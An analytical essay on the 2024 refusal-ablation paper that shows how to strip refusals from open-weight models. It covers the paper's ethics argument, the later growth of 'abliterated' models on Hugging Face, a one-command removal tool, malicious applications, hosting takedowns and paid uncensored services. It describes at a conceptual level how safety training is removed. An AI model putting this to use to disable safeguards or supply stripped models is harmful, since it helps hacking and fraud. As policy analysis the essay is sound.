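The post's premises show only that some people could already do what the new method does. To conclude that an easier method changes nothing important, the argument must also assume that the people who want stripped models can already make them or get them from someone who can. The post leaves this assumption unstated, but Nanda later supplied it. He had reasoned that anyone who really cared about having a jailbroken model would fine-tune one, and that with open models one such person is enough to supply everyone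 else. He has since said that he underestimated the demand.

### What changed in the paper

Arditi and colleagues first posted the full paper on 17 June 2024 and revised it on 15 July and 30 October. In the final version's ethics statement, they again start from the fact that fine-tuning can jailbreak open models. They acknowledge that their own method, which costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open weights, but maintain that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing open models.

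| | Forum post, 27 April | Final paper, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | Fine-tuning already undoes safety training cheaply | Fine-tuning can already jailbreak open weights |
| Refusal ablation | Simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning | Simpler than fine-tuning; under $5 for 70 billion parameters |
| Public base models | A premise of the argument | No longer a premise |
| Effect on risk | None | A slightly lower bar, but no substantial change |

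"No new risk" means that the marginal risk is zero, so it would be refuted if even one person misused a stripped model that they could not otherwise have had. "No substantial change" means that there may be such people, but they are few or can do little damage. The second conclusion is more plausible but harder to check, because it depends on how many more people would remove refusals and what they would do with the resulting models. The team did not estimate either in the post or the ethics statement.

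The authors may have dropped the base-model premise because they had observed that base models don't follow instructions. That observation would have contradicted an argument in the same paper that a base model is as good as one with its refusals removed.

The final statement adds a point that was not in the April argument. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the risk of misuse from current models may be relatively low but could soon become significant as models improve. This is a reasonable defence of publishing in 2024, but it does much less to justify the method staying public afterwards, since anyone can apply the method to later models too.

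Nanda had made a related point in the comments under the April post. He didn't believe models could yet help terrorists make better biological weapons, but he thought refusals would matter a good deal once they could. He also expected that people would want to offer such models through an API. If the most dangerous models stayed closed, a method that works only on open weights could not be used on them. But the post contains no argument that developers would keep them closed, and one of its stated aims was to help people decide whether to release more powerful models openly.

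### A new method with an old result

In the summary of the April post, Arditi and colleagues called refusal ablation a "novel jailbreak technique" that required no fine-tuning. In the abstract published by NeurIPS, they described it as "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning", a comparison that is not in the preprint's abstract. They therefore presented the method as new and easier when describing their scientific contribution, but as adding little or no risk when discussing ethics.

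The scientific claim and the ethical claim can arguably both be true, because they are about different things. The method and the understanding behind it were new, but people misuse the result, an open chat model that no longer refuses, and such models already existed. Similarly, a chemist who finds a cheaper way to make a drug that pharmacies already sell has made a real discovery without giving anyone access to a drug they couldn't already get.

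The reply does show that refusal ablation created no new kind of misuse and left the worst outcome unchanged, since the most capable attackers could already do the same things with a fine-tuned model. It does not show whether refusal ablation made existing misuse more common, and an easier method can increase the number of people who misuse models even if it isn't the first. The team in effect accept this in the final paper, where they concede that the method makes refusals easier to remove.

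How much the method lowered the barrier depends on what had been keeping people out. Money was probably the smallest obstacle. Fine-tuning the largest Llama 2 cost under $200, and the new method cost under $5. Both figures are upper limits, so the saving may not have been fortyfold, and few people with a serious plan for misusing a large model would have given it up over $200. The saving also did not last, because fine-tuning soon became much faster.

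The more important advantage was that the method needed no harmful examples or training run, since both were obstacles for a hobbyist who could run a model but had never trained one. Before April 2024, such a person would have had to wait for someone else to remove a model's refusals and share the result. That might happen quickly for a famous model, but it might never happen for an obscure one or for a version that a company had adapted for its own use.

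Nanda's point that one person is enough only partly answers this. Popular models were always likely to attract someone with the right skills, but for the many less popular ones, an easier method increases the chance that at least one person will do the work. His point also assumes that whoever removes a model's refusals shares the result and that the shared version is good, which was only partly true of Llama 2 in 2023.

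Given what people knew in April 2024, the premises supported the conclusion that publishing would add a small but unknown amount of risk, mostly from people with modest skills, rather than no risk at all. The team wrote something close to this in October.

### Whether it was better than fine-tuning

In the comments on the April post, researchers debated whether refusal ablation was any better than fine-tuning. They were discussing the value of interpretability and said little about risk, but the answer matters for both.

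Nanda had described the project as a test of whether the team's understanding of a model let them do something useful on a real task, since interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves into thinking they have understood a model. He tentatively thought the team had succeeded, though less than he would have liked. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the method was not a useful improvement on existing ways of removing refusals and so gave no reason to trust the interpretability behind it.

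Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this went too far. He argued that the team had chosen one of a fairly small number of practically important problems and found something interesting there. He considered that better evidence than searching a model for anything interpretable and reporting whatever turned up. But he agreed with the commenter that the method was not yet close to doing anything useful beyond what well-tuned existing techniques could do.

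Nanda sided with Shah. He considered a cheaper way to remove guardrails a real result, though the opposite of a useful one. He also said he would want more benchmarking before claiming too confidently that the method was cheaper, and that he didn't see it as a qualitative improvement on fine-tuning. He and his colleagues had been less cautious in the post, where they called the method "even simpler and cheaper" without qualification.

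Participants then discussed which method someone would choose if they only wanted to remove refusals and had no interest in interpretability. One doubted that anyone who fine-tuned carefully would end up using refusal ablation. Another replied that fine-tuning can be troublesome and expensive, and asked for evidence that it was better. Nanda said, fairly speculatively by his own account, that ablation might be better when memory or computing power was scarce. He was content to have found a new technique that was a bit worse than fine-tuning. Elsewhere in the thread, he said one of ablation's main selling points was that it was easy and cheap, since it could jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes.

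He also had the example of Simon Lermen, who had led the fine-tuning study of the largest Llama 2 but used refusal ablation on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 when he needed a model without refusals for other research. Andy Arditi, the first author of the refusal study, helped him, so the case shows little about how easily a stranger could use the method. It does suggest that even an expert who could have used fine-tuning instead found the new method convenient.

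The sceptics' doubts about the method helped the ethical argument for publishing it. If a careful attacker would choose fine-tuning anyway, refusal ablation gives that attacker nothing, and the claim of little added risk looks stronger. Nanda's defence of the method makes that claim look weaker, because he thought it might beat fine-tuning when memory and budget are limited, as they are for an amateur with a single machine.

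The paper contains the direct comparison that was missing in April. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned one model to remove its refusals and compared the result with refusal ablation. Fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but they noted that preparing the data for it takes effort. Because fine-tuning is the older method, this supports the reply that the outcome was not new. It also means that "more efficient" in the conference abstract must refer to the work saved, not to a more compliant model.

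The comparison covers only one model, and experts carried it out. The size of the added risk depends mainly on how many beginners succeed with each method and how long they need, which would take a different experiment to measure.

### What publication was meant to achieve

Arditi and colleagues also gave positive reasons for publishing. They thought the work was scientifically important as further evidence of how brittle safety fine-tuning was. They hoped it would motivate more robust fine-tuning methods for safety and lead to better decisions about whether to release more powerful models openly.

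These benefits have to be measured against the same baseline as the risks. If publication added little risk because everybody already knew that safety fine-tuning was easy to undo, it also taught them little. If the demonstration changed minds because the method was so much easier than earlier ones, that ease also made the method more usable.

The benefit that best survives this test comes from the new finding, the single direction. The fine-tuning studies did not explain what changed inside a model when it stopped refusing, whereas a single direction gives developers something specific to work on. For instance, safety fine-tuning that spread refusal more widely through a model might be harder to undo, an approach the earlier results did not specifically suggest.

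The hope of influencing release decisions was less well supported. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, the forum version of their 2023 study, Lermen and colleagues had already criticised Meta for releasing leading models without a clear process for assessing their dangers, and had warned that future models would be able to do far more harm. Meta still released Llama 3 in April 2024, nine days before the refusal post. Developers who had kept releasing models after the fine-tuning results were unlikely to stop just because refusals could now be removed for $5.

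Readers also drew different lessons from the evidence. One commenter under the post argued that developers should not train a model that could materially help someone design a biological weapon, or should destroy it once they discovered the ability, rather than release it with safeguards and hope that nobody found a way around them. Another thought that researchers worried about catastrophe should not treat refusals as a safety matter, since a model that does what its user asks is working as intended. This commenter therefore saw little benefit in making refusals more robust.

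Arditi and colleagues could not easily have shared the scientific finding without revealing the attack. The main evidence that a single direction controls refusal is that models largely stop refusing when it is removed, so anyone who understands the finding knows roughly how to carry out the attack. Arditi remarked in the comments that going from suppressing the direction while a model runs to permanently changing the model's weights was not a big conceptual leap.

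The authors could have left out the demonstration code more easily than any other part of the release. The post linked to it, and readers could run it themselves. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, it mainly helped less skilled people, for whom refusal ablation was most likely to make a difference. Code also lets other researchers check a result quickly, which is a good reason to share it. But in April the authors argued for disclosing the methodology as a whole and did not weigh the demonstration separately.

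### How soon others might have found the method

A dispute about credit in the comments on the April post is some evidence that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. The team did not make this argument in the post itself.

Andy Zou, the lead author of the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*, complained through a co-author that his group had already shown the result. *Representation Engineering* describes finding directions in Vicuna, an open chat model, that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and using them to make the model refuse more reliably. It does not report getting past refusals, but the code that the group published alongside it included a demonstration that did so by pushing the model in the opposite direction.

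Arditi replied that his team had not known about the demonstration, which covered a single prompt on a single model. They had tried the same general approach but had not consistently got past refusals while keeping the model's answers coherent. Zou's side answered that their models did remain coherent. On 28 April, the day after publication, Arditi and colleagues added a related work section to the post, acknowledging that their results on causing refusals overlapped significantly with Zou's.

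Nina Panickssery had also published an early attempt to bypass refusals by altering a model's internal activity, but by her own account it damaged the model's coherence too much to be useful. According to Arditi and colleagues, in a later study published under the name Rimsky, she and her colleagues could change how a model answered multiple-choice questions about refusal but could not bypass refusals in free-form replies. In the dispute, she argued that the April work was new relative to both her own work and Zou's. She was not a neutral judge, because she had advised the project and later became one of the paper's seven authors, but she was also playing down her own claim to priority.

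Other groups had already developed separate parts of the method. Belrose and colleagues had erased other concepts, including gender and grammatical categories, from models in 2023. In early 2024 Zheng and colleagues found that several open models clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts internally. In the final paper, Arditi and colleagues added more similar methods from 2024 to their discussion of related work.

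The team originally set out to trace the individual components that produce a refusal, but found only a rough outline that taught them little. Nanda later described the single direction as a fallback idea. He already considered it standard wisdom that models represent most concepts as single directions, so he had not thought the paper a big deal. Someone who started from that assumption and only wanted to remove refusals would have had a shorter route to the method.

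All this makes it likely that another group would have published something equivalent fairly soon, though perhaps within a year rather than within weeks. Many specialists knew the ideas, but a version that worked across 13 models was still uncommon. Zou's demonstration had been public for about six months, yet the closest attempts anyone mentioned in the dispute were limited to one example or had damaged the model. Panickssery, who had worked on the problem herself, said that it was easy to reduce refusals but hard to remove them completely without getting the details right.

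If that estimate is right, publication in April 2024 made the method available some months earlier than it would otherwise have been. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this, but it limits how much of the later misuse can be attributed to the decision to publish. The harm from those extra months depends on how much damage people could do with 2024 models whose refusals had been removed, which the team judged to be fairly little.

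## What people did with the method, 2024 to 2026

Neel Nanda had expected little demand for refusal ablation, because anyone who really wanted a model without refusals could already fine-tune one. By April 2026, he had acknowledged real demand in a comment under Arditi and colleagues' original post, writing "I was wrong on that one". He counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each.

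Nanda guessed that people took up the method because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others had written good libraries and tutorials for it. He thought this mattered most to open-source developers with few resources. But he still believed that open models without refusals would have been available either way, because one person can supply everyone else.

### Making a stripped model and getting one

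Nanda could be right about availability even if he is wrong about demand, because making a model without refusals takes far more effort than downloading one. Suppose 1,000 people want such a model. Ten would spend up to 20 hours getting one, 90 would spend up to three hours, and the other 900 would give up after ten minutes. Fine-tuning takes 15 hours, refusal ablation takes two, and automated ablation or downloading a finished model takes ten minutes. The table shows how many people end up with the model they wanted.

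| Situation | Fine-tuning (15 hours) | Refusal ablation (2 hours) | Automated ablation (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares the results | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone wants the same model, and its makers share it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| There are 50 models, 20 people want each, and makers share | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If nobody shares their modified models, each reduction in the work required brings in everyone who would do the new amount but not the old. If 1,000 people all want the same model, one of the ten most determined uploads it and the other 999 download it. An easier method may still lead more people to make their own copy, since some like to, but it gives nobody a model they could not already get.

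When people want many different models, the result lies in between. The ten determined people each fine-tune the model they want, so at most ten of the 50 models lose their refusals and at most 200 people get what they want. Ablation is easy enough for 100 people to use, two for each model, so all 50 models lose their refusals.

The prediction that anyone who cared to remove refusals would simply fine-tune a model is about the people who make such models. The number of models with refusals removed tests that prediction fairly directly, but it is a much poorer measure of how many people gained access to one.

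### How many stripped models there are

Uploaders usually label models that no longer refuse, so the simplest way to count them is to search for the label. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with any of three labels that mean much the same thing, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer. In September *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, by the French web consultant Guézennec (2026), reported 8,159 models with "abliterated" in their names.

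The July count covers three labels but is barely larger than the May count, which covers one, so the searches probably worked differently and the figures don't form a proper series. The number of labelled models still clearly grew, and it grew faster than the platform as a whole. Lin and colleagues use a figure of about 700,000 models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories there in November 2026. The platform had grown a little less than fivefold, while models labelled "abliterated" had multiplied at least tenfold over a shorter period. They still made up about one in 400 of the total.

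Researchers have tried to count uncensored models more carefully. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words that uploaders use to show that a model lacks safeguards. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, ran a similar search and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results into original models, repackaged copies and false positives. The table compares their counts with that of Lin and colleagues.

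| Study | Period | Models found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598, about three quarters of them compressed copies | Includes base models that never had refusals |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | 8,608 from 1,303 accounts | Search words such as "roleplay" also catch models that nobody stripped |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement |

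The 10a Labs study is the most useful one for counting producers because it separates the initial removal of safeguards from later copying. People repackaged each modified model an average of 2.4 times, mostly to compress it. Counting every upload as a separate removal would more than triple the total.

A label also doesn't guarantee that a model complies. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models. They complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. He chose the 20 partly because they were large and recent, so they may be better than the typical upload.

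### Growth before and after April 2024

Lin and colleagues' monthly count of new uncensored models was already rising before the refusal post, and it reached 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj found the steepest growth in the second half of 2024, as one would expect if refusal ablation had triggered it.

But several new open-weight models also came out in the same months, and Sokhansanj noticed that the number of modified models tended to jump after major releases. Growth slowed in 2025, when, by his account, fewer notable base models appeared. Llama 3 had come out just before the refusal post, so monthly totals can't separate the method's effect from that of having new models to modify.

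The methods people used are better evidence. By mid-2025, Lin and colleagues could attribute 548 models to refusal ablation and 1,620 to training or fine-tuning, excluding merged models and compressed copies. Many models with refusals removed therefore came from people who did not need the new method, as Nanda had said. The counts do not show that people still preferred fine-tuning, because it began about two years earlier in the data.

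NPR cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that by the spring of 2026 abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those whose refusals had been removed by other methods. This comparison and the earlier one use different definitions, and many uploaders never state their method. 10a Labs found no sign of the method used for 21% of its originals. Even so, a rise from one in four to a majority within a year is too large for definitions alone to explain.

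Fine-tuning had not become harder that year, so people must have preferred the newer method or been unable to use the older one. The newer method did not clearly give them a better model. When Lin and colleagues tested 12 models made by each method, the fine-tuned ones answered 77.6% of harmful prompts and the ablated ones 68.0%. With so few models, the gap may be due to chance, but Arditi and colleagues' own comparison found a gap in the same direction.

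Shared software also seems to have mattered, as Nanda suspected. Of the 548 ablated models, 180 came with a note identifying the script that produced them, and these notes pointed to only six scripts. Most of these producers were therefore running someone else's code. The 2024 paper may have interested them, but they did not have to implement its method.

### What happened when a tool automated the work

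In November 2025 a developer released a free tool that performs refusal ablation with a single command. Until then, according to 10a Labs, a person had needed a working knowledge of a model's internals or of fine-tuning. The underlying finding stayed the same, so the release is close to a natural experiment on what happens when the method takes much less effort to use.

| | Before the tool (22 months) | After the tool (about 4.5 months) |
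|---|---|---|
| New original models a month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Known producers by the end of the period | About 640 | Over 1,055 |
| New producers a month | About 29 | About 92 |

The last row follows from the one above it. New producers arrived about three times as fast as before. The rise from 640 to 1,055 understates this change because the count of producers is cumulative.

The tool's users made 132 models in its first month, or 55.5% of that month's originals. That leaves about 106 models made in other ways, slightly more than the earlier monthly average for all methods combined. So the tool seems mostly to have added models rather than replaced ones that people would have made anyway. Its users were also more likely to publish again. About half published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

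So several hundred people wanted a stripped model enough to run one command, but had not made one when it took more skill. Removing most of the effort would have changed little if effort had not been holding anyone back. This is the best evidence against the prediction that anyone who cared would simply fine-tune, and it is consistent with Nanda's explanation of his mistake.

The jump from 89 to 338 a month probably exaggerates the tool's effect, because an average over 22 months hides any rise that was already under way by autumn 2025. There is also no comparison group, and Hugging Face as a whole was growing quickly. By early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals, which leaves roughly 150 a month from other or unidentified methods, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may have been made with the tool but not labelled, since 10a Labs could identify a further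 17% of all originals only as refusal ablation of some kind. If not, something besides the tool was also raising output.

A few very active accounts also influence the totals. One of them used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days, which is a large share of the families anyone might want. In the invented example, automation can get the obscure models covered either by giving each its own producer or by letting one person work through the whole list.

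### Why this cannot settle the effect of the 2024 paper

When Arditi and colleagues published refusal ablation in April 2024, the alternative was fine-tuning, and the new method still required programming skill and some understanding of a model's internals. The tool of November 2025 removed the need for most of that skill, which people had still needed to do refusal ablation by hand. Hundreds of people began using the method after the tool appeared, but that increase does not show that the 2024 publication had a similar effect.

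The 10a Labs data also doesn't allow a useful comparison of the periods before and after April 2024. Collection began only four months earlier, in January, and the study reports a single average for the period up to the tool's release. Even in a monthly breakdown, the release of Llama 3 that April would make it hard to isolate the method's effect.

The automation depends on the 2024 finding, so the paper is a distant cause of it. That matters less if someone else would have published an equivalent method in the meantime. The tool came 19 months after the post, and given how close other groups were in April 2024, an equivalent finding would very probably have been public by then. The same tool could have followed from it. The developer's decision to automate the method seems to have done more to increase the number of producers in late 2025 than the researchers' decision to publish.

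### What people built with stripped models

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for programs that run on stripped models and found 1,643. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before the tool existed, so these counts don't show that the increase in producers after November 2025 led to more users.

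10a Labs attributes the timing to a popular registry of ready-to-run models, which had matured by mid-2025 and let developers install a stripped model with one command. Of the applications, 43% mention that registry in their documentation and 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

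The creator of that family was already writing about uncensored models in 2023, and Lin and colleagues cite his essay for the technique of training on data with the refusals removed. The most widely used supplier therefore did not need refusal ablation to start. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that the most common model among 52 commercial websites running on uncensored models was a derivative of Llama 2 from 2023, which 18 of the sites used.

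This is close to the case in which everyone wants the same model and one uploader is enough. Most application developers wanted something that worked and was easy to install, and they used it when it became available. They were not waiting for a better way to remove refusals.

The explanation fits, but 10a Labs did not test it. The study has no comparison with ordinary AI applications, which may have grown just as fast in 2025. It also ends in early March 2026, about four months after the tool's release, when developers may not yet have built much with the new models. GitHub projects are also a poor measure of how many people download a model and talk to it privately, since those conversations leave no public trace.

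Download counts are a closer measure of private use, but they are also hard to interpret. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of modified models by September 2025, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. Models published by five uploaders accounted for 60.6% of the modified-model downloads. But Hugging Face does not publish how many different people downloaded a model, and one person may download the same model many times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), written with access to the platform's internal records, found that outdated automatic software inflates the totals for older models. It also excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which were more than half of those on the site, so many of the thousands of modified models have probably had hardly any users.

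### How much of the use is malicious

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classified the other 75% as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, even though general chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and document-processing tools made up another 16%.

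Lin and colleagues had reached a much lower figure a year earlier. Two security professionals reviewed the 229 GitHub projects the team had found and judged 14 to be malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. Most of the rest seemed benign to them. Part of the difference may be real, because the later study covers more recent projects and many more hacking tools, but 25% is not a settled rate of misuse. Most of the 1,643 projects are also obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or about seven each.

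Of the 52 commercial websites that Lin and colleagues confirmed, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and its cheapest subscription cost $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Most advertised a product, but in the others experienced members explained how to build a free substitute.

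NPR gathered more recent anecdotes. A person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended the automated tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Neither account shows that the model provided anything useful.

Uncensored models also have ordinary uses. Security researchers want models that will discuss attacks, and the police may use one to simulate a terrorist plot. In his training courses, Guézennec asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question to show students what safety training changes. No study has measured how common these uses are compared with harmful ones, which is very difficult to do because people use downloaded models privately.

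### The dispute over hosting

Most users download their models, so the sites that host stripped models influence access more than any single producer does. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it for any of them. According to Stokel-Walker, the company has difficulty drawing a line between unrestricted tools and those intended for cyberattacks.

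In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. It left up another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same person, who claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading that one. Other uploaders' models with similar advertising also stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment. The company may have been acting on complaints. According to Lin and colleagues, in 2025 it did not look for such models itself and stepped in only when users reported them.

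Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledges that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he considers it different to offer the finished models to everybody and thinks someone should discuss that with Hugging Face. The evidence on applications supports him, because use seems to have risen more with ease of installation than with the number of models.

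The developer of the automated tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine", and he argued to NPR that a few large companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on technology ethics, thinks the possible benefits of stripped models do not outweigh the risks, especially since nobody can control a model after its release. Andy Arditi told Transformer that he felt torn. According to a summary of the article for Taiwanese readers, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Arditi would like researchers to look for something between a model that its developer fully controls and one with almost every restriction gone, so that people could adapt a model to their needs without removing all its safeguards.

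It is uncertain how much a stricter policy would achieve. The profile and models of one of the busiest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting data but before it published its report. He had published 936 compressed copies, and 10a Labs expects other people's copies to remain in circulation. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. Deleting an original therefore does little. Repackaging is more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the copies, so action against them would reach more users, although others could take over the work.

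Automation makes hosting rules even less effective. In the invented example, a ten-minute tool doesn't change access while people share their models freely, but if a platform stopped the sharing, everyone could still make their own. The real tool's developer appears to have anticipated this, since NPR reports that he is working to keep the tool available in case platforms remove stripped models. A takedown policy would have kept more people from getting these models before November 2025 than it would now. It could still limit access to the largest models, which few people have the hardware to run or alter at home.

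### Paid access

Companies have begun to host models with their refusals removed and sell access to them, so customers don't need hardware that can run the models. This was still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models.

Venice.ai offers 144 models. Besides reselling models made by hobbyists, it commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of the model family that dominates the GitHub applications, according to 10a Labs. It charges customers $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to its own uncensored model. It also sells a model whose refusals were removed with the automated tool. The commissioned model can also be downloaded, and hobbyists have published 73 repackaged versions of it.

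At the end of August 2026, Abliteration, a start-up named after the method, released a model based on GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had published that month. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese article compiled from the foreign press, reports that the company removed the refusals by ablation. The company sells the model for offensive security work and for testing other systems and AI agents, and seems to be targeting developers who find the leading companies' safeguards too cautious.

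Paid access lets people use a large stripped model without owning the equipment, but it also means a provider can again refuse a customer. One provider, Abliteration, says its models will not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Someone who downloads a stripped model faces no such limit, so paid access leaves slightly more control in place, provided that the seller uses it.

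Some products sold as "uncensored" are not open models with their refusals removed. In August 2026 Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reported that a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes another such service, which the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum. It can generate malware. We can't attribute these services to refusal ablation without knowing which model each one runs on, and their sellers have little reason to disclose it.

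Abliteration's critics were more concerned about a company openly selling the result than about the method itself. One investor, Ejaaz Amahadeen, warned of a grey market for firms that want jailbroken models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous abilities without any oversight. The US government had introduced voluntary safety checks for the main AI developers that summer, but they did not cover open models, and no federal policy required developers to build safeguards into their models.

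## The argument applied to stronger open models, 2025 and 2026

In October 2024, Arditi and colleagues considered the risk of misuse relatively low but thought it might soon become significant, so their reassurance about refusal ablation applied to the models of that year. People now use much the same method on far more capable models.

### Extra uses and harm per use

The harm that an easier method adds is the product of two quantities:

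added harm = extra uses × harm per use

Extra uses are uses of stripped models that would not have happened without the method. Harm per use is the average harm from an extra use, beyond what the same person could have done with a search engine or a model that still refuses. Most uses do no harm, so the average depends on what share are malicious, how often the model makes a malicious attempt succeed that would otherwise have failed, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

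Suppose that an easier method leads to 10,000 extra uses a year, that 100 of them are malicious, and that each successful attack costs its victims $100,000. Assume also that only the success rate of these attacks changes from one generation of models to the next.

| | Weak model | Stronger model | Much stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra uses a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious uses among them | 100 | 100 | 100 |
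| Attacks that succeed because of the model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Average harm per use | $1 | $10 | $50 |
| Added harm a year | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

An assessor would have been right to call the added harm negligible for the weak model, but that assessment is badly out of date for the much stronger one. This is true even though nobody has improved the method or found a new use for it.

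Stronger models would not make the April 2024 claim of no new risk out of date, because that claim implies no extra uses, and therefore no extra harm, however much harm each use could do. The October version is more believable, but it allows for a few extra uses, so it holds only while each use does little harm.

The same product helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of publishing it in April 2024. If the paper only made the method available up to a year earlier, the extra uses it caused fall mostly within that year, when models were weak. A researcher who discovers a similar shortcut today can't rely on this, because publishing it would lead to earlier uses on much stronger models.

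### Evidence that harm per use has grown

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. That gap is close to what harm per use is meant to measure, although a model can show a dangerous ability in a test without causing harm.

Hacking is the best-measured case. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, kept pace with a leading closed model from February for the first 11 steps, then stalled. A full run cost an estimated $46. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, so a real network would have been harder to attack.

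Two months later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested it on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a hostile website. A stronger model can make one stage much cheaper without making the whole attack much more likely to succeed.

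Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report does not establish that anyone had first removed a model's refusals.

People who used open models for hacking may not have needed to remove their refusals. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from mid-2026. According to The Decoder, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks or carry them out. Since a model that already complies has no refusals to remove, refusal ablation may be responsible for few extra uses in hacking, where harm per use has visibly grown. That would change if developers trained their models to refuse such requests more firmly,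 because more people would then have a reason to remove the refusals.

Other harms never depended much on a strong model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The growth in the invented table applies to tasks that used to require skill, and much less to tasks that simpler tools already did well enough.

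### How far open models are behind closed ones

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be longer, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

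Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. The estimate depends a good deal on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that combines 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the fairer comparison.

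In hacking, the gap seems to be wider than three months. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened again. Both estimates also came out before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI's own results were more favorable to GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding known software flaws. Axios reported that this was higher than the scores of two leading American models.

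AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders who can use the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards. AISI also cautions that its July results do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

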